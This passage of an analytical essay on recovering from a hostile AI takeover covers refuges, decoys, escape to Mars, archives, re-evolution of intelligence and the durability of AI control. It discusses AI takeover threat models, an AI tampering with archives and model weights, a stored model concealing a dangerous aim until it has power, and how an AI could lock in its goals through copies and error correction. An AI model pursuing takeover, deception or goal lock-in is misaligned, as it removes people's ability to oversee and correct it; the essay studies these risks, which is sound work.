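| Ten submarines with island bases | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion |
| Small remote island | 100–1,000 | possibly thousands of years | little, if people already live there |
| Moon colony | 80 | indefinitely, if self-sufficient | $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year |

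The figures for submarines and islands come from Turchin and Green, who assume the converted submarine's voyage would end before its food ran out. Jebari estimated the cost of the Moon colony.

A rich country could easily afford the cheaper refuges. If US citizens were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for projects that mainly benefit future generations, their government could justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year on such projects. Shulman and Thornley think in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this would be enough to build extensive refuges.

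### Beckstead's test

A refuge helps humanity recover only if the people in it can do something that other survivors can't. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) describes building one as a bet that a global catastrophe will occur, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will be able to help civilization recover when nobody outside could do so alone.

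Refuges would make little difference in most disasters. Earthquakes and hurricanes would leave plenty of people and supplies elsewhere, so humanity's survival wouldn't depend on a refuge. Climate change, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts could damage the environment for so long that waiting in a refuge wouldn't help. Tiny self-replicating machines that consumed the biosphere would destroy the refuge too.

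Beckstead also considers runaway AI and alien invasion too strong for refuges, because such powerful hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". Beckstead doesn't argue the point further or consider a weaker AI. Beckstead also leaves out totalitarian regimes, partly because refuges would be of limited use against them. An AI that let people live but stopped them from rebuilding would have much in common with such a regime.

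Refuges look more useful after a food crisis or a social collapse, but Beckstead points out that many places and groups already serve the same purpose. Switzerland has enough bunker space for its whole population, submarines are at sea, and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern industry. A purpose-built refuge might still help by keeping skilled people, food and tools in one isolated place. Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014) reports that the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had paid for Beckstead's research, found the generally pessimistic conclusion persuasive.

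Turchin and Green think that more disasters than Beckstead allows are severe enough to make refuges necessary but weak enough for refuges to work. They use asteroids as a rough guide. About 97 percent of large impacts would leave enough people alive without refuges, a submarine refuge could make the difference in about 3 percent, and about 0.1 percent would kill everyone anyway. But they agree with Beckstead that a malicious superintelligence would always be too strong for a refuge to help.

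Refuges might help against a less capable AI if it could stop ordinary towns from rebuilding but couldn't find a small group in hiding. If it controlled only part of North America, millions of people elsewhere could rebuild without a refuge. If it had good sensors and weapons everywhere, it would probably find the refuge. Unlike an asteroid, an AI could also become more capable after the initial disaster, so it might find a refuge in its tenth year that it couldn't find in its first.

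### Hiding or rebuilding

In 1936 a Russian family called the Lykovs fled religious persecution and settled deep in the Siberian forest. They hid there without outside contact for 42 years, until the pilot of a geologists' helicopter noticed their garden in 1978. By then the mother had starved to death after a bad harvest. The family had lost technology instead of rebuilding it. Their metal pots had rusted away, and they had no way to make new ones.

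People hiding from an AI would become easier to find if they tried to rebuild, because they would need more people, fields, fuel and trade. Two hundred people using 2 kilowatts each would release 400 kilowatts of heat, which groundwater might carry away unnoticed. A small electric steel mill would release about a hundred times as much. The people would also outgrow their refuge. A population of 1,000 growing by 1 percent a year would reach a million in about 700 years, and most would have to live on the surface long before then.

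People who never left their refuge might survive, but civilization would not recover. If they came out and built furnaces and power stations, the AI could find them the same way it would find any other town. Hanson's plan, in which survivors live as hunter-gatherers, only postpones this problem. They might go unnoticed for thousands of years, but if the AI was still working when their descendants industrialized, it could stop them then.

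A hidden group could make some progress before taking that risk. Its members could teach their children science, copy books, breed hardier crops and design machines without producing much heat or smoke. If the AI had a 5 percent chance of stopping them in each year that their work was visible, cutting the visible part of rebuilding from 50 years to 20 would raise their chance of finishing from about 8 percent to about 36 percent. But however good their designs, people who had never run a blast furnace would probably make serious mistakes with their first one.

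Some features that help in other disasters would be dangerous with a hostile AI. Turchin and Green would paint a refuge submarine yellow and have it send out a constant sound signal so that navies wouldn't mistake it for a warship, but they say the crew should be able to turn the signal off.

### Could the AI overlook a refuge?

A remote refuge takes more resources to attack. Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might not bother to hunt down small groups in remote places if they posed no immediate risk, though they warn that its calculation could change. During the Second World War, German ships used remote islands in the Southern Ocean as secret bases, so the Allies sent cruisers to search for them at Kerguelen, even though almost no one lived there.

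Remoteness protects people best while a hostile AI is weak, because it would have too many islands to search. Turchin and Green put the total at around a million, of which tens of thousands could support people. If an AI had one aircraft and checked one habitable island a day, it would need about 80 years to check 30,000 of them. With 100 aircraft and enough bases, it would need ten months.

People could also try to be poor targets. The online post *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* recommends living far from valuable ores, or on a boat, in case an AI takes the Earth apart for materials. If the AI attacks only people who threaten it, the post recommends being as harmless as possible. According to the post, only another AI could threaten a sufficiently advanced AI, so it would probably spare people who weren't trying to build one. One commenter answered that people kill a lot of harmless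 ants, and that people would have to be useful to the AI, or at least require more resources to kill than they took from it.

Even if the AI spared survivors because they seemed harmless, this would protect them only until they began to recover. By then the AI might have built more aircraft, which would make an attack easier.

Decoys could make it harder for a hostile AI to pick out a real refuge. In the Second World War, Britain lit fires in open country at night so that German crews would bomb fields instead of cities. Survivors could light fires in empty valleys or leave heaters running in abandoned mines. But a bomber crew had only minutes to choose a target, whereas an AI could return for a closer look. If it inspected ten suspicious sites a month, 99 decoys would protect one real refuge for ten months at most, and about five on average. The decoys would also show the AI that somebody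 was trying to mislead it.

### Could people wait until the AI failed?

Waiting in a refuge makes most sense when the hostile machines can't be replaced. Turchin and Green imagine a computer virus that makes an army of drones attack people indiscriminately. People on an island without robots could survive until the drones ran out of fuel, batteries or ammunition, and a submarine crew could wait in a remote part of the ocean. A damaged AI with no working factories might fail in much the same way. A self-sufficient AI would make new drones, so people might have to wait for centuries, and the AI might never fail.

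Having several refuges would improve the chance that at least one lasts that long. If there were 20, each with a 0.5 percent chance of discovery every year, the chance that at least one was still hidden would be about 82 percent after 500 years, but only about 12.5 percent after 1,000. Disease, accidents and inbreeding would reduce these chances further, particularly in a refuge of 100 people.

The calculation also assumes that finding one refuge wouldn't help the AI find the others. That would be hard to arrange, because large projects leave records. During the Cold War, the US government hid a bunker for Congress under a resort hotel in West Virginia, and a journalist exposed it. An AI that had taken over the world's computers could search building permits, bank payments, emails and old satellite images much faster than a journalist. If one organization had built all 20 refuges, a list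 of its suppliers might reveal them all.

Existing communities have an advantage as refuges because nobody had to order their construction, though maps and censuses record most of them. People who moved after the takeover would leave fewer digital traces but would also have fewer supplies.

The people in a refuge would also need to know when to come out. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier, hid on a Philippine island for 29 years after the Second World War ended because he thought the leaflets announcing its end were an enemy trick. People hiding from an AI would have better reason to be suspicious, since the AI could broadcast false news of its own defeat. If they heard nothing, the AI might have broken down, or it might only have stopped using radio.

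People in a refuge could send out scouts, but the AI might capture them or follow them home. Listening to distant settlements to learn whether they had rebuilt would be safer. If other towns ran factories for decades without an attack, the AI had probably failed or stopped trying to prevent recovery. But by then those towns would already be leading the recovery, and the refuge could contribute less.

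People beyond the reach of a damaged AI wouldn't need to hide if they could defend their computer networks. In that case, a country with farms, universities and several million people would be much more valuable than a hidden bunker, because it could start rebuilding immediately and might grow strong enough to defeat the AI.

### Could people escape to Mars or another star?

People would be harder for a hostile AI to reach if they left the Earth. Jebari estimates the cost of a Moon colony by scaling up the projected cost of a four-person base to 80 people, roughly the number who may have first settled the Americas. Jebari warns that the real cost could be two or three times higher, not counting the industry a self-sufficient colony would need. A Mars colony would probably cost even more.

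Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, wants to settle Mars partly as a backup for humanity. According to Gizmodo, which cites the New York Times, Musk explained this plan in 2012 to Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis replied that it would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Musk was reportedly speechless, and later invested in DeepMind.

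Business Insider took the story from the same newspaper report, so its account isn't independent confirmation. Hassabis has also told the story himself. In the version in Windows Central's *DeepMind Thinks AI Will Do All the Work*, he asked Musk, "What if AI was the thing that went wrong?" Windows Central dates the meeting to 2014, but Google bought DeepMind in January of that year, so 2012 fits better with Musk's investment.

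Hassabis's objection is strong if the AI still has rockets, since machines don't need air or food and can wait for years before acting. The AI might not even need to send machines. A Mars colony would rely on computers for its air, water and heat, so an AI that broke into them by radio could kill everyone inside. The colonists could cut off contact with Earth, but their settlement's heat would still make it easy to detect on a cold planet.

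If the collapse had destroyed the AI's rockets and transmitters, a self-sufficient colony on Mars could build without interference, and might return to Earth with more advanced technology than the AI still had. But nobody lives on Mars yet, and an early colony would probably depend on supplies from Earth and fail without them, even if the AI ignored it.

Leaving the solar system would give people a longer head start but might not save them. Turchin and Green think an interstellar ship couldn't outrun a dangerous AI. A ship travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light would take about 420 years to reach the nearest star system, 4.2 light years away. A probe ten times as fast would take 42 years, so the AI could launch one nearly 378 years later and it would still arrive first. The passengers might escape if they went somewhere unexpected and the AI hadn't seen them leave. *How to survive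 in an AGI cataclysm* mentions another hypothetical option, turning minds into software and transmitting them towards other planets, but somebody there would need a receiver.

### Seeds, cells and archives

Unlike a refuge, a store of seeds or data needs no food and may produce no heat. But it can't restore anything until somebody finds it, understands it and is free to use it.

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 on a Norwegian island in the Arctic, keeps copies of seeds from collections around the world. In 2015, scientists who had lost access to their collection near Aleppo during the Syrian civil war withdrew some of their seeds from the vault. They grew them in Lebanon and Morocco and later sent fresh copies back. This required transport, land, several growing seasons and the help of people in undamaged countries.

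Survivors of an AI takeover might be able to do something similar, because an AI worried about rivals would have little reason to stop them from growing better wheat. But seeds would do more to keep people alive than to bring back industry. The vault is also easy for an AI to find and reach, since its location is public and it is near an airport. If the AI wanted people to go hungry, it could destroy the vault with one missile or guard the door.

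Technical knowledge would be more useful for rebuilding, and so more threatening to the AI. The Long Now Foundation has made disks with text and drawings that people can read through a microscope. Survivors could use such a disk without electricity. A hard drive holds far more but needs a working computer and may fail within decades.

An AI could alter an archive instead of destroying it. If it changed one temperature in a chemistry manual, readers might blow up their workshop and conclude that the process was too dangerous. It could also add plans for a radio that secretly broadcast its location. People could detect many such changes by comparing copies from different places or testing instructions cautiously. This would be harder if the AI had changed every copy they could reach. Printed books and engraved metal are harder to change in bulk than files on connected computers, so old libraries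 might be safer than digital archives.

The Arch Mission Foundation, an American nonprofit, has tried to put an archive on the Moon, where it would be safe from most disasters on Earth. It sent about 30 million pages on an Israeli lander that crashed there in 2019. Thin nickel disks held most of the pages as compressed digital data and tens of thousands as tiny images that people could read through a microscope. The foundation thinks the archive probably survived.

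Other proposals would preserve living material. In 2021 engineers at the University of Arizona described a lunar store of seeds, spores, sperm and eggs from 6.7 million species, and calculated that delivering it would take about 250 rocket launches. In 2024 a group led by Mary Hagedorn of the Smithsonian Institution suggested keeping frozen animal cells in craters near the Moon's poles. Sunlight never reaches the floors of some of these craters, so the cells could stay frozen without power.

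The Moon is a poor place to keep anything that survivors need for rebuilding. By the time they could build a rocket to fetch it, they would already have most of the technology it was supposed to restore. Frozen cells would be even harder to use than books, because growing animals from them requires a laboratory and, for mammals, a living mother or an artificial womb.

Lunar archives make more sense as messages to another civilization. In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Turchin (2018) describes leaving records as Plan C, to follow if people fail to prevent a catastrophe (Plan A) and then fail to survive it (Plan B). A later civilization on Earth, if one ever appeared, might use the records to revive humans. In another 2018 paper, Turchin and the engineer David Denkenberger proposed burying data and human DNA under the Moon's surface, where the information might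 last around 100 million years. Ideally, the message would explain how humanity had died, to help its readers avoid the same fate.

A later civilization would have to notice the archive on the Moon, so Turchin and Denkenberger would mark the site with a large geometric pattern of craters or trenches. An AI with a telescope could see the pattern too. Without a marker the archive would be safer, but the later civilization might never find it. The plan therefore works best if the AI has stopped operating or never had a reason to care about the Moon. An AI still watching the Earth could also stop the later civilization before it built its first rocket, whether or not the archive survived.

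### Could a stored AI help people recover?

People could also store an AI that shared their aims. The weights of a large AI model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can fit on a single hard drive. Survivors with a server and a small power supply could use the model to learn medicine and engineering, repair machines, and look for ways to avoid detection. It would be much easier to use than a library, because people could describe their problem and ask what to do.

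A hostile AI would have more reason to destroy a backup AI than any other backup, because the backup AI could become a rival. Turchin expects a non-benevolent AI to prevent any other AI from appearing. The hostile AI might therefore search every known archive and the old data centres, and attack if it found a server it couldn't explain.

Engraved metal might preserve a stored model's weights for thousands of years, but the stored processors needed to run it might fail within decades. People who waited 500 years for the hostile AI to break down might then have to rebuild the chip industry without the model's help.

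Survivors would also need a good reason to trust the model, because they could otherwise hand control to a second misaligned AI. The model's developers might have trained it with the same methods that produced the hostile AI. They might also have tested it carefully and still missed a dangerous aim that it would reveal only once it had power over people.

The hostile AI might also replace the weights with those of a model it had trained to mislead people. The makers could guard against this with a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing even one number would almost certainly produce a different code. The makers could stamp the code on metal tags and give the tags to people in many places, who could later recalculate the code from the file and compare the two. But they would need a computer that the AI hadn't tampered with, and a match would show only that the file was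 unchanged, not that the original model was trustworthy.

Even a trustworthy model would be much weaker than a hostile AI with thousands of times more processors. Its best chance of helping to defeat that AI would be in the first months after the collapse, when the AI might be short of power and spare parts and the model's stored hardware would still work. With the model's advice, a few survivors might then be able to cut the power to the AI's last data centre. A century later, the model might be more useful as a teacher, helping people run clinics and farms without attracting the AI's attention.

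## Could intelligence evolve again on Earth?

Even if no humans survived in any refuge, another species might eventually build a civilization. Earth will probably stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, far longer than apes took to evolve into humans and develop technology. A virus that killed every human and then died out would not prevent this. A hostile AI could prevent it only by keeping control for much longer than it took to defeat humanity, or by doing much more damage to the planet than that defeat required.

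### How likely is a second technological species?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill estimates a more than 50 percent chance that some other species would develop higher intelligence, technology and a culture that accumulates knowledge, provided that most other mammals survived. This is a personal judgment that he doesn't support with a calculation. A footnote to the same essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* adds that the most likely ways for intelligent life to end would also seriously threaten Earth's long-term habitability.

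Carl Shulman considers a more favourable case, in which a disease kills every human but generally spares other animals. Chimpanzees share an ancestor with us that lived only several million years ago, so he thinks they would be well placed to evolve human-like intelligence. If primates died too, more distant relatives might evolve it instead.

However, real diseases often cross between closely related species. Ebola has killed many gorillas and chimpanzees, so a pathogen that killed every human might also kill their most likely successors. Chimpanzees have also had as long to evolve as humans since the two lineages separated, and they have not learned to farm or make fire.

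Toby Ord is less hopeful than MacAskill. He told Big Think that re-evolution is a kind of safety net but offers "a much smaller chance than people imagine". The same article describes an old dispute between two palaeontologists. Simon Conway Morris argues that evolution repeatedly produces the same solutions, such as eyes and wings, and that tool-using crows and problem-solving octopuses suggest intelligence is one of them. Stephen Jay Gould argued that life's history would turn out entirely differently if it ran again from the start.

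One online forum post estimates about a 0.05 percent chance that no new intelligent species would evolve on Earth. Humans appeared about 66 million years after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The writer doubled that to get an average wait of 132 million years for a new intelligent species and assumed that Earth would stay habitable for a billion years, which gives a probability of e^(−1,000/132).

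That estimate is far too confident because it relies on a single case. If no intelligent species had appeared after the asteroid, nobody would be here to make the estimate. Any species that wonders how often intelligence evolves will find that it evolved at least once, even if the odds were a trillion to one.

### The hard steps model

Humans appeared when Earth was about 4.6 billion years old, roughly halfway through the Sun's life of about 10 billion years. The physicist Brandon Carter based a 1983 argument on this timing. He found it strange because what makes a star burn out has nothing directly to do with what makes animals intelligent. Intelligence might typically take much less time to evolve than a star provides, or much more, but it would be a coincidence if the two times were about the same.

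If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, humans should have appeared when Earth was young. Carter concluded that it typically takes much longer than that. Most planets would then become uninhabitable before observers evolved, and the few that produced observers would usually do so late.

Carter explained the long wait by proposing that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps. Carter's later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all within time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. With four steps, a planet that stayed habitable twice as long would be about 16 times as likely to produce intelligent life.

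The model also links the number of steps to the time Earth has left. On a planet where all the steps happened, their dates should look like *n* points scattered at random across the planet's habitable period. These points divide the period into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the last gap is the time remaining. If Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and has a billion years left, the last gap is about a fifth of the total, which suggests four hard steps. This estimate is loose, and one analysis found that as many as 12 steps would fit the evidence.

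In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) used the dates of past evolutionary transitions to estimate how long each would usually take. The transitions were the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They started by assuming that each transition's average waiting time could be anywhere from a fraction of an hour to 10 billion billion years, with equal weight on every tenfold range in between. They then updated these weights with the fossil dates and corrected for the fact that only planets where every transition happened have observers.

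The dates ruled out very short waits but not extremely long ones. In a version with only two transitions, the origin of life and the origin of intelligence, less than 3 percent of the final weight went to waiting times short enough to give Earth more than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligent life.

Much of this pessimism comes from the starting assumptions, because the fossil record cannot show whether the average wait is very long or far longer still. In a version with three transitions, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to cap the average waits at about 40 billion years to put 10 percent of the weight on rates that gave intelligent life a better than 10 percent chance. They think such a cap would be unreasonably strict. They also acknowledge that their result would not hold under the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that favours theories on which more observers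 exist.

### Which steps would have to happen again?

If other mammals survived, evolution would not have to repeat the origins of life, complex cells or sex. If all the hard steps came early, intelligent life could therefore be extremely rare in the universe and still be likely to return to Earth, and MacAskill and Snyder-Beattie's group would both be right.

The spacing of the steps gives some support to this possibility. If hard steps are about a billion years apart on average, the 340 million years since vertebrates were established on land probably include at most one. But one hard step would be enough to prevent a second civilization, and Carter's original list included "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

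Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that step could have been so hard because human language may depend on a particular combination of genetic changes that were useless separately. Each change would then have had to spread by luck. If 40 such changes each had even odds, the chance of getting all of them would be 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But if natural selection favoured each small improvement in communication, as the psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argue, language could have evolved gradually, much as the eye did.

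The group also tested a version in which intelligence could not begin to evolve until vertebrates lived on land. This made short waiting times look more likely, but more than 60 percent of the probability was still on rates that gave intelligent life less than a one-in-a-trillion chance. A second, independent case of human-like intelligence would rule out the longest waits. Biologists have found more than 40 independent origins of multicellular life, but no second technological species.

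### The case against hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that there may have been no hard steps. It proposes that humans appeared late because Earth became suitable for them only late in its history. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88 percent. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9 percent of Earth's history.

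Mills and colleagues also question whether events that seem to have happened only once were improbable. Other lineages may have made the same transition and then died out without leaving recognizable fossils. Or the first lineage to succeed may have taken all the food and space, so later ones never got started.

They apply this second idea to humans. Tool use, problem-solving and social learning occur in many animals, and some researchers think modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Humans may therefore have "pulled up the ladder" behind them, preventing other species from evolving similar intelligence. If so, human extinction would remove that obstacle, and another species might evolve such intelligence fairly quickly.

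Competition from humans can't explain why nothing built a civilization earlier, though. Oxygen levels were high enough for nearly 400 million years before humans existed, yet no dinosaur or early mammal is known to have smelted metal. Mills and colleagues point out that an industrial civilization from that long ago might have left no recognizable trace, but this only makes it less certain that there wasn't one. Marsupials in Australia evolved in isolation for tens of millions of years without producing anything like a human. *Children of time* notes that complex cells and bodies are necessary for a technological civilization but not sufficient, as millions of other species show.

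Mills and colleagues don't think they have disproved the hard steps model. They propose testing it by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of distant planets, because oxygen should be common on old Earth-like planets if the early steps were easy. But this test would provide little evidence about the last step, which matters most if chimpanzees or other mammals survive.

### How much time does Earth have left?

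The Sun is slowly getting brighter. As Earth warms, reactions between rainwater and rock remove carbon dioxide from the air faster, and plants may eventually have too little of it to grow. If these reactions respond only weakly to temperature, carbon dioxide will stay higher and heat will kill the plants instead.

For decades, most researchers expected land plants to last about another billion years. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, raised the estimate to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years, assuming that carbon dioxide removal depends only weakly on temperature. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) examines two processes that might shorten this lifespan and finds that at least another billion years remains likely.

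*Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) gives the newest estimate, based on 29 simulations with a three-dimensional climate model that showed less warming than the simpler models behind most earlier estimates. If carbon dioxide falls fast enough to keep the temperature steady, plants starve in 1.35 billion years, or in 1.84 billion if some, such as cacti and water plants, can live on a tenth of the usual minimum carbon dioxide. If carbon dioxide stays at today's level, most land plants die of heat in 1.68 billion years and all of them in 1.87 billion. These are upper limits, and in a different three-dimensional model the oceans start to boil away in 1.1 billion years.

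Animals may have less time than plants. *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (Ozaki and Reinhard, 2021) estimates that oxygen will stay above 1 percent of its present level for about another 1.08 billion years. A species that needed open fires would have less time, because fires need nearly 90 percent of the present level.

Mammals could die out much earlier. Farnsworth, Lo and Valdes (2023), in *Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly*, expect the continents to merge in about 250 million years and suggest that the resulting climate may be naturally inhospitable to mammals. But Nautilus' *Pangea's Second Coming Won't Be Chill* argues that continents drift slowly enough for mammals to evolve a tolerance for heat. Birds or another group might also survive better than mammals.

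These dates matter less than the average waiting time for a new technological species. If such a species is equally likely to appear in any year, the chance that one appears within *T* years is 1 − e^(−*T*/β), where β is the average wait:

| Time left | What sets the limit | Average wait of 132 million years | Average wait of 1 billion years | Average wait of 10 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
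| 250 million years | Heat on the next supercontinent | 85% | 22% | 2% |
| 500 million years | Ord's estimate for complex life | 98% | 39% | 5% |
| 1.08 billion years | Loss of oxygen | over 99.9% | 66% | 10% |
| 1.8 billion years | Death of the last plants | over 99.9% | 83% | 16% |

MacAskill's estimate of a more than 50 percent chance that intelligence evolves again within 500 million years implies an average wait of less than about 720 million years. I find that plausible if most mammals survive, but nobody has good evidence for it.

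A longer future for Earth also weakens the hard steps argument slightly. If Earth has 1.86 billion habitable years left, the remaining time is nearly a third of its total habitable period, which suggests two or three hard steps instead of four. Fewer hard steps make it less likely that human intelligence was one of them.

### Harling's example

Because another species might take over, two disasters that both kill every human can differ greatly in how much they destroy. Harling (2020), in *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, compares an engineered pathogen that infects only humans with an asteroid 15 kilometres across that leaves no land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms. Harling supposes that the pathogen has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity within a century and the asteroid a 0.01 percent chance. If intelligence then fails to return in 70 percent of cases after the pathogen and 95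 percent after the asteroid, the chances of losing both humanity and any successor are:

pathogen: 1% × 0.70 = 0.7%

asteroid: 0.01% × 0.95 = 0.0095%

The pathogen is 100 times as likely to end humanity but only about 74 times as likely to end intelligent life on Earth for good. Harling made up the numbers to illustrate the method. He also assumed that killing 99 percent of people would lead to extinction, which Shulman disputed, so the example works better with a pathogen that kills everyone.

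Harling treats AI differently, reasoning in a footnote that an unaligned AI that caused human extinction would probably also wipe out any equally intelligent beings that evolved later. The chance of re-evolution would then be zero, so a 1 percent risk of extinction by AI would remain a 1 percent risk of losing everything.

### Would an AI stop the next species too?

Harling's footnote is correct only if the AI is still working and still hostile when the successor appears, or if it has already made Earth unfit for complex life. How long the AI would have to wait depends on what it left alive. The times below show how long evolution took to get from each starting point to humans, though a second attempt could be much faster or slower:

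| Most advanced survivors | Time evolution took to reach humans |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | about 6 to 7 million years |
| Small mammals | about 66 million years |
| Early land vertebrates | about 340 million years |
| Single-celled organisms with complex cells | about 1.8 billion years |
| Bacteria | about 3.8 billion years |

An AI that killed people with a disease and spared chimpanzees might have to keep watch for millions of years. If only small mammals survived, it might have to last ten times as long. An AI with a one-in-a-million chance of failing permanently each year would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of lasting seven million years.

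If the AI did last, monitoring the planet would take little effort. People took about 12,000 years to get from the first farms to the first microprocessors. An AI that inspected the planet once every thousand years would probably see fields and villages long before anyone could threaten it, and it could destroy them with very few machines. It would be doing deliberately what Mills and colleagues suspect humans did to their rivals by accident. But its equipment would have to work each time it restarted, and its goals would have to give weight to a threat millions of years away.

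An AI that ruined the planet could prevent intelligence from evolving again even if the AI broke down soon afterward. If waste heat from its factories boiled the oceans and only bacteria survived, evolution would have to start almost from the beginning and repeat early hard steps such as the development of complex cells. Intelligence took nearly four billion years to evolve the first time, and Earth has less than two billion habitable years left.

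An AI that left Earth in good condition might not prevent intelligence from evolving again. It might move its factories into space, where sunlight is constant and room is plentiful, and leave the planet alone. A new intelligent species could then evolve undisturbed, though it might find the rest of the solar system already occupied. The AI might also leave behind a small monitoring station, which would have to last as long as a larger system.

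The footnote is also wrong about an AI that stopped working soon after killing everyone, perhaps because nobody was left to run its power stations. Other animals would then be in much the same position as after a pandemic. One forum commenter tentatively guessed that at least 90 percent of the ways humans might die out involve intelligent AIs or other conditions that would severely limit a new species. An AI that caused the extinction would belong in that group only if it survived or wrecked the environment.

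### Civilizations from other planets

MacAskill thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe, even if all life on Earth dies or intelligence never evolves here again. If re-evolution and alien settlement each had a 50 percent chance, there would be only a 25 percent chance that neither happened.

That combination is probably too optimistic. If Earth's surviving mammals produced no civilization in half a billion years, that would suggest intelligence is hard to evolve, so aliens would probably be rarer too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think humans may be the only intelligent civilization in the observable universe.

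In another footnote, MacAskill writes that if an AI wiped out humanity, the civilization it built would plausibly also prevent aliens from settling here. Stopping them would take far more power than watching chimpanzees, because the aliens would already have crossed interstellar space.

### Would another species count as recovery?

On Greaves's impartial view, another species could take our place if it shared our intelligence and sentience. MacAskill similarly writes that preventing human extinction affects who occupies our part of the universe more than whether anyone does.

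A successor species might still want very different things from us. One reader of Harling's post expected a civilization descended from cats to share our concern for power, sex and offspring, though it would love kittens instead of human children. Descendants of octopuses, which mostly live alone and die soon after breeding, might have much less in common with us. But humans have also held values that most people today find appalling, so a human future might not be better than one shaped by the descendants of cats.

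Harling's calculation can include this uncertainty. Let *r* be the chance that a successor evolves and *v* the value of its future relative to a human one. The expected share of value lost when humans die out is 1 − *rv*. After Harling's pathogen, *r* is 0.3. Someone who considers the successor's future just as good would count 70 percent of the value as lost, and someone who considers it a tenth as good would count 97 percent.

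A new intelligent species would restore almost nothing for people who care about humanity in particular. Human languages, religions and families would be gone, and the new species would owe humans no loyalty. At best, it might find an archive with human DNA and choose to bring people back, but they would then depend on its goodwill.

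## How long could the AI's control last?

A human dictator could also stop survivors from rebuilding. A warlord who held the last working dam might burn rival workshops for the same reasons an AI would. But the warlord would eventually die, and the heirs might not keep burning workshops. If an AI takeover is harder to recover from than a human tyranny, much of the difference must come from how long the AI's control would last.

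### Why human regimes fall

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, begins its case for lasting control with the reasons past governments fell. Foreign powers conquered many of them. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec Empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies defeated it. An AI would have no foreign enemies if it controlled the whole world, but it would have many if it controlled only the land around a dam.

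Regimes also change when their leaders die. The economist Bryan Caplan found that totalitarian governments ended either through defeat in war or because new leaders relaxed the system, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. In a post on Econlib (2005), Caplan explains that such governments need successors who believe in the system, but they also have to keep up with freer countries, and contact with those countries makes successors doubt it. He therefore worries most about technology that solves the succession problem and about moves towards a world government. An AI that took over the world could solve the succession problem and act as a world government.

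Freedom from ageing may matter less than Caplan suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, and an ageless AI would have to avoid those too to keep control.

Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or officials join them, but such defections would threaten an AI only if it still relied on people. New technology has also weakened established rulers, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues think it implausible that an invention would let a powerless group overtake a ruler that can make as many loyal AIs as it wants. A damaged AI with few chips could make fewer of them, so it would have less protection against an unexpected invention.

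A human dictator could gain many of the same advantages from advanced AI. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines Stalin making digital copies of himself in the 1950s and giving them every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. Without outside interference, that regime could last indefinitely. The main danger is therefore a ruler, human or AI, that can copy itself exactly.

### Copies and error correction

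Lock-in means that some important feature of the future has become very unlikely to change. An AI that wanted to lock in its own rule would have to preserve its goals without damage. A computer stores those goals as part of a long string of ones and zeros, and radiation or worn-out hardware occasionally flips one of them. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong with probability:

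3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | about 1 in 3 million |

Each extra pair of copies makes an error about 30 times less likely. But the AI has to repair the copies regularly by correcting any that disagree with the majority. Without repairs, if each copy had a 1 percent chance of damage every year, about half would be damaged after 70 years, and majority voting would be useless.

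A theorem in information theory shows that more efficient error-correcting codes can make the chance of error in a long enough message as small as desired while using only a fixed multiple of the original space. Calculations need protection too, because errors can build up from one step to the next. A computer can do each step several times on separate hardware and use the most common answer. The extra hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion-step calculation needs about twice as much per step as a million-step one.

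Voting doesn't help if an earthquake destroys the whole building, so the AI would also need copies in distant places. Suppose it has five sites, each with a 1 percent chance of destruction every year, and needs a year to replace a lost site. The chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, which comes to about 1 in 10,000 over a million years. With only two sites, it would lose both about once every 10,000 years.

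These calculations assume that nothing strikes every site at once and that the AI still has the power and machines to run its copies and replace worn-out disks.

### Surviving natural disasters

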